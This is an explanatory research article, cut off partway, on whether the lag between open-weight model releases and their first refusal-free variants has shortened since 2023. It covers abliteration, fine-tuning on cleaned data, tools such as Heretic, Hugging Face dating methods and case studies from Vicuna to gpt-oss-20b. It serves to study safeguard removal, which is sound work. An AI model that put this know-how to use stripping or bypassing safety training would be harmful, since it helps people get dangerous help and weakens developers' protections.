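# Has the time between an open-weight release and its first refusal-free variant shrunk since 2023?

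## What a refusal-free variant is and what is being timed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a language model learns in training and uses to turn input text into output text. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Once the developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, posts the files, it no longer controls them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but others will remain on private disks.

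Developers train most of the major open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, and other people often publish altered copies that no longer do. The wait for such a copy is the difference between two dates. To tell whether it has shortened since 2023, we first have to decide what counts as such a copy and which dates to use.

### Base models, chat models and refusal

Developers build a language model in stages. The longest stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The developer then tunes the base model on example conversations so that it follows instructions, which produces a chat model. Part of that tuning is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives the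 examples of asking how to make explosives from household items and how to plan a school shooting. A popular chatbot will probably reply to either request that it is illegal, harmful or against policy.

Hartford, an early maker of refusal-free variants, explains in *Uncensored Models* that a model learns when to refuse, and in what words, from tuning examples that contain refusals. This learned behavior is stored in the model's weights. Companies that run closed models can also filter inputs and outputs, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch such filters off. Trained refusals are among the few safeguards that are part of the released files.

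A refusal-free variant is a published derivative meant to answer requests that the developer's chat model refuses. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a profile of the people who make and redistribute these derivatives, uses a similar definition, which covers the deliberate removal of trained refusals but excludes external filters. Jailbreaking means wording a prompt so that an unaltered model complies, and the developer of a hosted model may later stop that prompt from working. The altered models surveyed in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) carry the change in their weights, and anyone can redistribute them.

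In practice, the definition has no sharp boundary. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main hub for model files, for terms that included "roleplay", and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for "NSFW" and "lewd" among other words. A model tuned to write erotica may still refuse to write malware. A looser definition that counts such models will tend to give an earlier date for the first variant.

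### The routes to a stripped variant

Some makers fine-tune (further train) the base model on conversations with the refusals removed, which is how the WizardLM variants of 2023 were made. Others fine-tune the developer's finished chat model until it complies. The newest method is abliteration, which edits the chat model's weights to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining.

Abliteration is based on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In the chat models tested, refusal depended on one direction in the model's internal activity, roughly a recurring pattern. The models originally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When this pattern was suppressed, they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, finds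 a distinct direction for each, and reports that several components of refusal remain after such an intervention. An edited copy may therefore still refuse some harmful test requests, and the share it refuses is called its residual refusal.

What a variant's release date measures depends on how the variant was made. Fine-tuning a base model doesn't remove the developer's safety training, because the base model had none, so making that training harder to remove would not delay this kind of variant. The time it takes depends on whether the developer published a base model, whether a cleaned set of conversations is already available, and how long the training run lasts (Hartford's took about a day on rented data-centre hardware). If the base model comes out before the chat model, a variant built on it can even be released before the chat model.

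In Hartford's case, the refusals came from tuning data that other people had generated with ChatGPT, so he had no safety training by the base model's developer to undo. Timing could reasonably start at the release of the base model or at the release of the tuned model whose refusals he wanted to avoid.

Fine-tuning a chat model and abliterating it both start with the developer's safety training in place. How long they take depends partly on how well that training resists removal, but also on the available tools and the number of people trying. A comparison across years can therefore mislead if the mix of methods has changed, as it probably has. WYSU cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which finds that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those stripped by other methods. Comparing a base-model variant from 2023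 with an abliterated one from 2026 means comparing a training run with an edit that programs such as Heretic now automate. A shorter wait would mean that people who wanted the variant got it sooner, but it would not show that safety training had become weaker.

### Which dates to subtract

The lag is a difference between two dates:

lag = date of the variant − date of the release

The release date here is the day the public could first download the weights, since developers sometimes announce a model earlier. When Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in mid-August, only selected security partners had access to it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. Counting from the announcement would add those weeks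 to the lag, although no outsider could have altered the model during them. If more developers delay publishing weights in this way, lags counted from announcements will grow even if people make refusal-free variants just as fast as before.

The date of the variant allows more choice, and three versions are worth keeping apart.

- **First-upload lag** ends when someone first publishes a derivative presented as free of refusals. It is the easiest to date, and "lag" without further description means this one.
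- **Working lag** ends with the upload of the earliest variant that a test has shown to answer what the chat model refused. The day of the upload counts, since the day of the test would mostly record how soon a tester took an interest.
- **Wide-use lag** ends when a variant first passes some stated level of use, such as a number of downloads.

People also use "lag" for the capability gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts that gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills. It would exist even if nobody removed a model's refusals.

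The three measures can change in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2023 model gets its first variant uploaded as refusal-free on day 10, and that this variant works and reaches wide use on day 30. A 2026 model gets its first such upload on day 1, but that copy still refuses most of what the original refused. A working one follows on day 12, and wide use again comes on day 30. The first-upload lag has fallen from 10 days to 1, the working lag has risen from 10 days to 12, and the wide-use lag has stayed at 30.

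The first-upload lag can shrink without any maker getting faster, because it is the minimum over everyone who tries. If *n* makers start on release day and work independently, with exponentially distributed times averaging *m* days, the first finishes after *m*/*n* days on average. Ten times as many makers would therefore cut the expected lag to a tenth. An upload also proves little about whether a variant works, because the maker chooses the label. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions an altered GLM-5.3 whose uploader claims a refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests, based on the uploader's own tests. Whether that copy works depends on the requests tested and the refusal rate one accepts.

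Wide use usually depends on people other than those who removed the refusals. 10a Labs distinguish producers, who remove the refusals, from redistributors, who turn the results into quantised copies, compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. Only 24% of the producers they identified also redistribute. In their account, a model that nobody has compressed and mirrored is published but not yet deployable, at least at scale. The wide-use lag therefore includes a wait for the redistributors, which could get shorter or longer regardless of what the producers do. The lag is also hard to measure. Sokhansanj notes that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine may download it again.

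### Why people make stripped variants

A common complaint is that safety training sometimes leads a model to refuse innocent requests. Some makers also object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told NPR that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Hartford argues that American popular values are not the only ones, and also appeals to ownership: "My toaster toasts when I want." Hartford also defends fiction with villains, erotic roleplay and plain curiosity, and makes the more technical argument that anyone who wants to build their own limits needs a model without someone else's already in it.

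Security testers want models that will discuss attacks. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, named cybersecurity research and catching bad actors as legitimate uses for refusal-free models, and a researcher at NCITE suggested that police might use them to simulate terrorist plots. There is also commercial demand. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a refusal-free variant from the creator of an established series.

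Some people also misuse stripped variants. WYSU reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. The best figures on how common misuse is come from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend stripped variants. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them and cybersecurity tools 16%, while 92 applications were for erotic roleplay or storytelling. The study classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. I would not rely heavily on the exact split, because a language model did the classifying and no human checked a sample. The figures also describe people who build on stripped variants, whose aims may differ from those of the people who make them.

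### Why the length of the lag matters

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal laborious. On that view, safety training delays removal, and the lag between a model's release and its first refusal-free variant is an attempt to measure that delay.

Delay is useful if defenders take advantage of it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. AISI describe the period before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. Refusals could lengthen that period a little by keeping a newly released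 open-weight model from helping attackers until someone removes the refusals. Defenders could do a good deal of patching in two months, but almost none in two days.

Even then, the lag can overstate how much protection a model's safeguards provide. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. When a chat model's safeguards are this easy to bypass, a refusal-free variant adds little.

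The reverse can happen when a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data. A refusal-free variant of such a model might appear within hours and comply with every request, but its answers on the filtered topics would be of little help. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out entire scientific domains can make safeguards more durable, although results so far are mixed.

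Public uploads also leave out variants made in private. Someone who wants a stripped model for a crime can make one and never publish it, so the first upload gives only the latest date by which a variant existed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledges in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from unrestricted distribution on a mass scale. The first-upload lag measures the time until public distribution begins, when people without the skill to strip a model can start to download one.

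## How release and upload dates are established

The shortest lags are a day or two, so an error of two days in the release or upload date can triple a lag or turn it negative. Few people record these dates on purpose, and most of the usable ones are by-products of how Hugging Face manages model files. The site keeps each model in a repository, a page with its own files and change history.

### The date of the release

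The best record of a release is usually the developer's announcement that the weights are available to download, because the developer decides when to release them and has good reason to publicise it. An announcement made before the weights are available, like that of GLM-5.3, does not establish the release date.

The creation date of the developer's repository is a less reliable guide to the release date. According to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*, a guide for uploaders, a new repository starts out empty and its owner can keep it private. A developer can therefore create the repository, upload the files and check them days before making it public. Counting from the creation date would add those days to the lag. The variant's repository may also be older than the weights in it, in which case using its creation date would make the lag look too short.

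Some models do not become available to everyone on the same day. Developers can require users to request access by sharing a username and email address, and approval may be automatic or manual. Hugging Face gives Meta's Llama-2-7b as an example. When the developer approves requests manually, outside users get the weights some time after the announcement, so a lag measured from the announcement includes their wait for approval.

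### What the hub records about a repository

Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* defines the creation date as the day someone created the repository on the hub. The company began storing these dates on 2 March 2022, so no repository has an earlier one. The repository for GPT-2, whose first recorded change dates from February 2019, must therefore have a creation date three years too late. This doesn't affect variants made since 2023.

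A more serious problem is that the hub records when a repository was created and last changed, but not when it became public. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an owner can switch a repository between private and public at any time, and a private repository does not appear in other people's searches. Owners can also rename repositories. Hugging Face does not say that either change resets the creation date. If neither does, a variant built in private in March and made public in May will carry a March date. The creation date is therefore only the earliest possible upload date.

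A repository's commit history can narrow down when a model was uploaded. Each commit is a saved change to the files, with an author, a title and a timestamp. The first commit in every repository is automatic and contains only a settings file, so it adds nothing to the creation date. The first commit that contains weights is more useful, because there was no model to download before it. For a very large model, even that commit may be too early, because Hugging Face's tool for large uploads splits the work into several commits. The model is fully uploaded only with the commit that completes the set. The hub also records when each large file arrived, in a listing meant mainly for measuring and freeing up storage.

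Commit dates can also be wrong, because Git, the version-control software that the hub is built on, can take a timestamp from an uploader's computer whose clock is wrong. In the data behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), which come from the hub's records, the creation dates start exactly at the March 2022 floor, but the dates of last change go back to October 2012, before Hugging Face existed.

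Owners can also erase a repository's history by squashing it, which permanently merges all the commits into one. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* explains that duplicating a model on the hub also reduces the copy's history to a single commit. Copying the repository by hand with Git keeps the full history, including commits older than the copy. If someone copies the developer's repository this way and then replaces the weights with refusal-free ones, the first commit with weights will be the developer's own, and the variant will appear to be as old as the model.

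The date a repository was last changed does not show when its files were first uploaded. The latest of the 18 commits to Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored*, one of Hartford's 2023 variants, is an edit to the description made at least five months after the first files were uploaded.

### Catalogues, archived pages and daily scans

Several companies run model catalogues that copy dates from the hub. These are useful when the original page is gone or has been renamed. If two catalogues give the same date, that is only weak evidence that the date is correct, since both probably copied the same field.

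An archived copy of a page, such as one in the Internet Archive, independently proves that the page was public by a certain day, which a creation date cannot do. But it gives only the latest possible date, since the page may have been up for weeks before the archive saved it. A saved copy of the hub's file list can also be vague because it shows relative ages, such as "over 1 year ago" for files of WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. A saved copy of the commit history is more useful because it shows calendar dates.

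A regular scan of the whole hub is better still. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, describes a program that has recorded the public metadata of all publicly available models on Hugging Face every day since early July 2025. Comparing daily scans could show when a repository became public to within a day. For the period before July 2025, Lambert and Brand had monthly download data that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers, which would not show when a hobbyist's variant appeared. Researchers can therefore date recent variants more precisely than those of 2023.

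### Two dates for a gpt-oss-20b variant

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, and huihui-ai, a prolific maker of refusal-free variants, published an abliterated version. PromptLayer's commercial catalogue entry, *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated*, lists the version's creation date as 6 August. A mirror of the same page on the Chinese hosting site GitCode, huihui-ai's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated* (2025), shows 3 September. The lag is therefore 1 day or 29 days, depending on which date is used.

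The two dates probably describe different events. PromptLayer shows the same fields that Hugging Face supplies for every model, such as creation date, last change, downloads and likes, so 6 August is most likely the creation date recorded by Hugging Face. GitCode shows its date next to the identifier of a single commit and a count of ten commits. That date may be when the latest commit was made or when someone set up the mirror, and neither would be the day of the first upload.

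The earlier date is the better one to use, but it doesn't prove that the lag was one day, because it marks the creation of the repository and the weights could have been uploaded later. The September date is an upper limit, because a mirror can't copy a repository that doesn't exist yet. The lag is therefore between 1 and 29 days, and probably near the low end, since a maker has little reason to create a page and leave it empty for weeks. The commit history on Hugging Face would show when the weights were uploaded, unless someone has squashed it.

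### A Qwen3.8-27B variant dated before the model

Alibaba reportedly released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, but one refusal-free variant has a reported creation date of 12 August. Taken literally, these dates give a lag of minus two days.

Time zones do not explain the gap between the reported creation date and the release date. The hub records timestamps in UTC, and 14 August began in China at 4 p.m. UTC on 13 August. If the reported creation date is in UTC and the release date is in Chinese time, the two events were at least 16 hours apart.

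Several ordinary explanations remain for the negative lag. The maker may have expected the release and created an empty repository in advance, or may have renamed an older repository that kept its original date. In either case, the variant is newer than the repository's date suggests. Alibaba may also have posted the weights somewhere before the reported release date. Finally, the maker may have had early access or a leaked copy. The lag would then really be negative, but it wouldn't measure how long the public waited after a normal release.

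The figure of minus two should stay out of any average until someone finds the commit that first contained weights. Replacing it with zero could also be wrong, because the maker may have created the page early and uploaded the stripped weights on 14 August or a week later. A more careful entry would be a lag of at least zero, with an upper limit set by the first dated evidence of the files, such as a quantised copy made from them.

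### One maker under several account names

The dates for Hartford's 2023 variants agree, but the changing account names cause confusion. Hartford first published the models under ehartford, and they later appeared under cognitivecomputations and then QuixiAI. Quixi AI describes itself as the former Cognitive Computations and directs readers to another account, dphn, for the Dolphin series, which includes Hartford and Fernandes's *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*.

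The moves between accounts do not seem to have changed the dates. The commit history of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored* (2023) has five entries, all from 18 June 2023: the automatic first commit, the upload of a folder and three edits to the description. The upload and edits are still under Hartford's old account name. Featherless AI's catalogue entry, *WizardLM 7B V1.0 Uncensored*, lists the model under QuixiAI with the same date. If Hartford had used the hub's duplicate function instead of moving the repository, the five commits would have become one.

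Hugging Face also redirects the old address of a renamed repository to the new one, as Wang learned in the site's forum thread *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*. For example, the ehartford address of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored* leads to a page showing the newer account name.

Lists compiled in different years would contain the same person under different names, so a reader could take QuixiAI in a recent list for a new maker. Such changes could account for part of any apparent growth in the number of makers. Dating a variant correctly requires following the repository rather than the account.

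### Finding every candidate

The first-upload lag depends on the date of the earliest variant, so a search that misses that variant makes the measured lag too long. The two main ways to search are by parent tag and by name.

Hugging Face's "base_model" tag records which model a derivative came from. Despite its name, the tag can point to any parent, including a finished chat model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader writes the tag in the model's description file. Unless the uploader also specifies the type of derivative, the hub infers whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), a merge of several models or a quantised copy. None of these categories shows whether refusals were removed. In *Add base_model*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that the company had considered encoding the different operations in more detail but chose to use one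 field for all of them.

A tag therefore shows parentage at best, and the parent may not be the one a researcher expects. PromptLayer's entry for the gpt-oss-20b variant lists its parent as a copy re-uploaded by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, rather than OpenAI's repository. A researcher who searched only for direct derivatives of OpenAI's repository would miss the variant. Finding it would require also searching for derivatives of those derivatives, which works only if Unsloth tagged its own copy correctly.

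Lambert and Brand use these tags to count derivatives of about 1,500 leading models. They include only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads and leave out quantised re-uploads. Both rules suit a study of adoption because they reduce noise, but they would be a poor choice for dating first uploads, where an unpopular variant still counts and a quantised copy may be the only remaining trace of a lost original. Even with the download rule, the count of derivatives jumps in June 2024, which Lambert and Brand attribute mostly to spam.

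Searching by name has a different weakness, because the words makers use in model names have changed. The search function in Hugging Face's software library returns models whose names contain the search word. Hartford's 2023 variants have "uncensored" in their names. "Abliterated" refers to a technique that grew out of research published in 2024, and "heretic" became common only after the program of that name came out in late 2025. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November.

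If we searched only for "heretic", the shortest possible lag would be 22 months for a model released in January 2024 but could be one day for a model released in January 2026. The lag would seem to have collapsed only because of the search term. Searching only for "uncensored" could produce the opposite error. If makers now prefer the newer words, the search would miss early variants of recent models and overstate their lags. Counts of variants have the same problem. Casper and colleagues point to hub searches for "uncensored" and "abliterated" when they write that thousands of models have had their safeguards disabled. Two searches like these are enough to show that there are many such models, but not how the number has changed since 2023.

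10a Labs used a much longer list, with 43 strong search terms and 12 that depend on context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. A keyword search can still miss names like Dolphin, which contain none of the usual words, so the group also collected every repository published by 15 known prolific producers. Together, the two methods produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into original variants, compressed copies, merges, datasets and false positives.

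GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates as false positives. The error rate of the final collection is unknown, because 10a Labs did not measure precision (how many of the accepted repositories really were refusal-free variants) or recall (how many of the real ones the search found). A modest error rate may not matter much for a count of thousands of repositories, but it can matter a great deal for a first-upload lag, which depends on a single repository. The lag comes out too short if GPT-5 accepts an ordinary fine-tune uploaded before the first real variant, and too long if it rejects that variant.

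The method also misses models outside Hugging Face, so a variant that appeared first on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, would get a later date or none. About 6% of the repositories had no identifiable parent, usually because they were compressed copies of models with invented names, so their lag cannot be calculated. The collection starts in January 2024, so it cannot provide a 2023 baseline.

### Deleted repositories

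When a maker deletes the first variant of a model, the next one looks like the first in search results, and the lag appears longer than it was. Deletion on Hugging Face is irreversible. The site returns the same "not found" error for repositories that were deleted, are private or never existed, so a dead link does not prove that a variant once existed.

Deletions could distort a comparison across years. Variants from 2023 have had three years to disappear, while those from last month have had a few weeks. If deletions accumulate over time, older lags will be overstated more than recent ones, and the lag will seem to have shrunk even if it has not.

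Surviving copies can correct part of the error. A quantised (compressed) copy often names its parent. For example, *Wizardlm 7B Uncensored*, by TheBloke, lists its parent as WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, under Hartford's original account name. That parent still exists, but if it had been deleted, the copy would show that it had existed and give a latest possible date for it, since nobody can quantise a model before it is available. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March, the first refusal-free variant is uploaded on 3 March, someone quantises that variant on 5 March, and its maker later deletes the original. If the next surviving variant dates from 20 March, the lag measured from originals alone is 19 days. The true lag is 2 days, and the quantised copy shows that it was at most 4.

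Copies disappear too. The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of refusal-free models, which it picked by searching for words associated with uncensoring in their names or metadata. The account and its models vanished from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had recorded them, so the same search today would find 936 fewer dated traces of earlier models. In some cases another account will have compressed the same original, but if it did so later, its copy would give a looser upper limit on the original's upload date.

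### Models that nobody has stripped yet

Some models have no known stripped variant, and so no second date to subtract, but they still carry information about the lag. If a model has been out for 60 days and nobody has published a variant, its lag is more than 60 days. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

Leaving these models out makes the typical lag look too short, as this invented set of eight models shows.

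| Model | Days watched | First variant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | day 1 |
| B | 60 | day 2 |
| C | 60 | day 4 |
| D | 60 | day 9 |
| E | 60 | day 30 |
| F | 60 | none so far |
| G | 60 | none so far |
| H | 3 | none so far |

If we drop F, G and H, the remaining lags are 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 days, and the median is 4. But F and G clearly belong in the slower half, so the true median must be higher. H is harder to place, because we have watched it for only three days.

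The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, handles both kinds of case. It estimates the share of models that are still unstripped after *t* days:

S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every day up to *t* on which a variant appeared

Here *n* is the number of models still unstripped and under observation just before that day's variants appear, and *d* is the number that get their first variant that day. On day 1, one of the eight models gets a variant, so the share still unstripped is 7/8, or 0.875. On day 2, one of the remaining seven does, and the share falls to 0.75. We stop observing H after day 3, which leaves five models on day 4. One of them gets a variant that day, so the share falls to 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60. On day 9, one of the remaining four does, and the share falls to 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45. The share is now below one half for the first time, so the estimated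 median lag is 9 days, more than twice the figure we got by dropping the unstripped models.

The bias is worst for recent releases, because a model that came out five days ago cannot have an observed lag of more than five days. Suppose seven models from 2023 and seven from 2026 have the same true lags of 1, 2, 4, 9, 30, 80 and 200 days, so the median is 9 days in both years. By now we would have seen variants of all the 2023 models. If we check the 2026 models five days after release, only three have variants, and the median lag of those three is 2 days. The median would therefore appear to have fallen from 9 days to 2. If we include the other four models, we can conclude only that the 2026 median is more than 5 days.

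The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the models we have watched only briefly are otherwise similar to the rest. That may be false if, for example, the newest releases in the sample are also the largest and the hardest to alter. The sample must also include models with no refusal-free variant, which can't be found by starting from a list of variants and looking up their parents. It is better to start from a list of releases, such as the one Lambert and Brand maintain, and search for variants of each. Even then, the search may miss a first variant that is private, deleted or under an unexpected name.

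## Dated uploads for small and medium models, 2023 to 2026

The best-documented lags are for small and medium models, which run on one graphics card or a few. A hobbyist can afford to alter such a model, so the lag depends mainly on how soon somebody starts and how long the work takes. The eight cases below are all well-known releases, from March 2023 to August 2026. We can measure each lag to the first refusal-free variant of any kind, or to the first one made by altering the developer's chat model. The second measure excludes variants built on a base model, which had no safety training to remove, and it gives a rather different trend.

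Most of the dates are accurate only to the day. If a model comes out on the 18th and a variant on the 19th, the calculated lag is one day, but the real wait could be anywhere from a few minutes to almost 48 hours. In general, two dates *k* days apart mean a wait of more than *k* − 1 days and less than *k* + 1. This uncertainty of up to a day in either direction is trivial for a two-week lag but as large as a one-day lag.

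Several of the variant dates come from Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models and shows a "published" date for each. That date is probably the repository's creation date on Hugging Face, so it would have the same weaknesses as other creation dates. For at least one model, *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*, the Featherless date of 20 July 2023 matches the day the maker committed the model to Hugging Face.

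### Vicuna and WizardLM, spring 2023

Before Llama 2, several groups built chat models by fine-tuning the original LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on text written by ChatGPT, which included ChatGPT's refusals. One of these models was Vicuna-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. The Vicuna Team (2023) announced it on 30 March 2023 and put the cost of training at around $300, so a hobbyist could afford to repeat the training with different data.

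On 14 April, reeducator (2023) uploaded *vicuna-13b-free*, a version of Vicuna trained on an "unfiltered" edition of the same kind of conversations, apparently starting again from LLaMA. The lag was 15 days from Vicuna's announcement, or a little less if the weights came out after it. reeducator kept replacing the files as the data improved, and the last commit dates from 26 May. Dating the variant by that commit would give a lag of 57 days.

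WizardLM came out about four weeks after Vicuna. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 instructions with answers from ChatGPT's model. The earliest files in their public repository date from 25 April. For licensing reasons, they published the weights as differences from LLaMA's, which users had to add to the original. Featherless' entry for a copy with that step already done, *wizardLM-7B-HF* (2023), is dated 26 April, so the weights were public by then.

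Hartford's variant, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, followed on 4 May. The commit history from Cognitive Computations shows that the model files were uploaded before two small fixes by another user, the later of them on 5 May, so the lag is 8 or 9 days. A third party, camenduru (2023), committed a quantised copy, *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GPTQ*, on 7 May, which independently shows that the original was uploaded no more than three days later than its own records suggest.

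Hartford's training run lasted only about a day, so most of the wait must have gone on other work, presumably noticing the model, cleaning its training data and renting the hardware. Some of that work did not need repeating for the larger version, *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (ehartford, 2023), which Hartford started on 9 May, five days after the smaller one. The 13B version has no clear lag because the WizardLM developers had announced only a 7B model at the end of April. Hartford may well have published an uncensored 13B version before an official one existed, which is possible only when training starts from a base model.

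### Llama 2, July 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, according to the licence text reproduced in *Llama 2 Uncensored*, a page from Ollama, which makes a program for running models at home. The release included a base model and a chat model that Meta had safety-trained. Two days later, on 20 July, georgesung (2023) committed a widely used uncensored variant, *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*.

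The training took about 19 hours on a single 24-gigabyte card, according to georgesung's description in *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*. Since the dates are two days apart, the whole wait was between 24 and 72 hours, and training took up between a quarter and four-fifths of it. That left little time for preparation, but little was needed because georgesung had already fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-7B on the same conversations and the same type of card. That earlier run took about 18 hours and was georgesung's first attempt at fine-tuning a language model, according to Hugging Face's *open llama 7b qlora uncensored*. When Llama 2 came out, a relative beginner could therefore repeat a familiar process, using data that Hartford had already cleaned.

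georgesung probably started from the base model, though the evidence is indirect. The description gives the starting point as "Llama-2 7B", without the "chat" that Meta adds to the name of its tuned version. The variant's own name does include "chat", but that could describe the result. Ollama's page says the makers followed Hartford's published process, and according to Featherless' *open_llama_7b_qlora_uncensored*, the earlier run started from a base model. None of these sources identifies the exact files, but a maker who wanted to avoid refusals and had a method for base models would have had little reason to start from the chat model.

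A less famous variant appeared a day earlier. Featherless' *Luna-AI-Llama2-Uncensored* (2023) dates it to 19 July, one day after Llama 2's release. A catalogue date alone could be misleading, but TheBloke (2023) made more than forty commits of quantised files to *Luna-AI-Llama2-Uncensored-GGML* that same day, so the model must have existed by then. Tap's *Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored* reports that the model was trained on over 40,000 long chats, using a machine with eight A100s, which are expensive data-centre cards. The extra hardware probably explains part of the head start over georgesung, who used a single card.

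Luna is an imperfect choice for the first refusal-free variant of Llama 2. Tap calls it uncensored, which is enough to count it when measuring the first-upload lag, but the description is more about friendly conversation than refusals. Tap also calls it a "Llama2 based Chat model", which could mean a chat model made from Llama 2 or a model made from Llama 2's chat version. If we exclude Luna, the lag for Llama 2 rises from one day to two.

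### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 2024

The lag for Llama 3 is easy to misjudge because its best-known refusal-free variant was not its first. Meta released the model on 18 April 2024, according to the licence in Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3*. Featherless' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates the best-known variant, failspy's abliterated copy of the 8B chat model, to 7 May. Measuring to that copy would give a lag of 19 days.

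At least one other abliterated copy was earlier. A list of models from Quixi AI includes an "Orthogonalized" (another term for abliterated) Llama 3 8B, last updated on 1 May. The list omits the year, but it must be 2024, given the surrounding entries. Someone had therefore abliterated Llama 3 8B within 13 days of its release.

Fine-tuning was faster still. Featherless' *Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* (2024) is dated 23 April, five days after the release. Orenguteng, the variant's maker, committed quantised files the same day in *Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-GGUF*, and bartowski committed another quantised copy the next day in *Lexi-Llama-3-8B-Uncensored-GGUF*. Orenguteng states in *Llama 3 8B Lexi Uncensored GGUF* that the variant is based on Llama-3-8b-Instruct, Meta's chat version, so it is suitable for a comparison of altered chat models.

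Others started from the base model and were no quicker. *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, by Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes, lists the Llama 3 base model as its parent. The 70B version of Dolphin existed by 24 April, the date on two of the quantised copies posted by a user named Petersen. That was six days after Llama 3's release, compared with one or two days for Llama 2 nine months before. The lag includes any other work the makers did on the model, which may explain part of the difference. The 8B Dolphin drew on ten datasets because its makers wanted coding and other skills from it, whereas georgesung had used one set of conversations.

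The abliterated copies were delayed for a different reason. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first publicly described the single refusal direction in late April 2024, after Llama 3 was released, so nobody outside their group could have used the finding on release day. The 13-day and 19-day delays therefore include the wait for the method to become public, and are poor evidence of how long the method takes once people know it.

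Meta (2024) dates the release of Llama 3.1 to 23 July, and the catalogue entry for mlabonne's abliterated copy, Featherless' *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024), is dated 24 July. The time to an abliterated copy had dropped from about two weeks for the previous Llama release to one day.

The same maker, Orenguteng, fine-tuned both models, taking five days for Llama 3 and three for Llama 3.1, going by the date of 26 July for the latter in Featherless' *Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* (2024). This is a modest reduction, and because the dates are precise only to the day, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to four days.

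The same catalogue lists a third Llama 3.1 variant, by huihui-ai, under the same model name as mlabonne's. Featherless' *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) gives its date as 23 September. Someone who found only this variant would report a lag of 62 days, although the first known variant appeared one day after the model's release.

### gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, 2025 and 2026

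OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, and PromptLayer lists 6 August as the creation date of huihui-ai's abliterated version. The lag is probably one day, although the mirror discussed earlier leaves open a lag of up to 29 days. If it was one day, huihui-ai was among the first to release a refusal-free version of gpt-oss-20b, after taking 62 days to do so for Llama 3.1.

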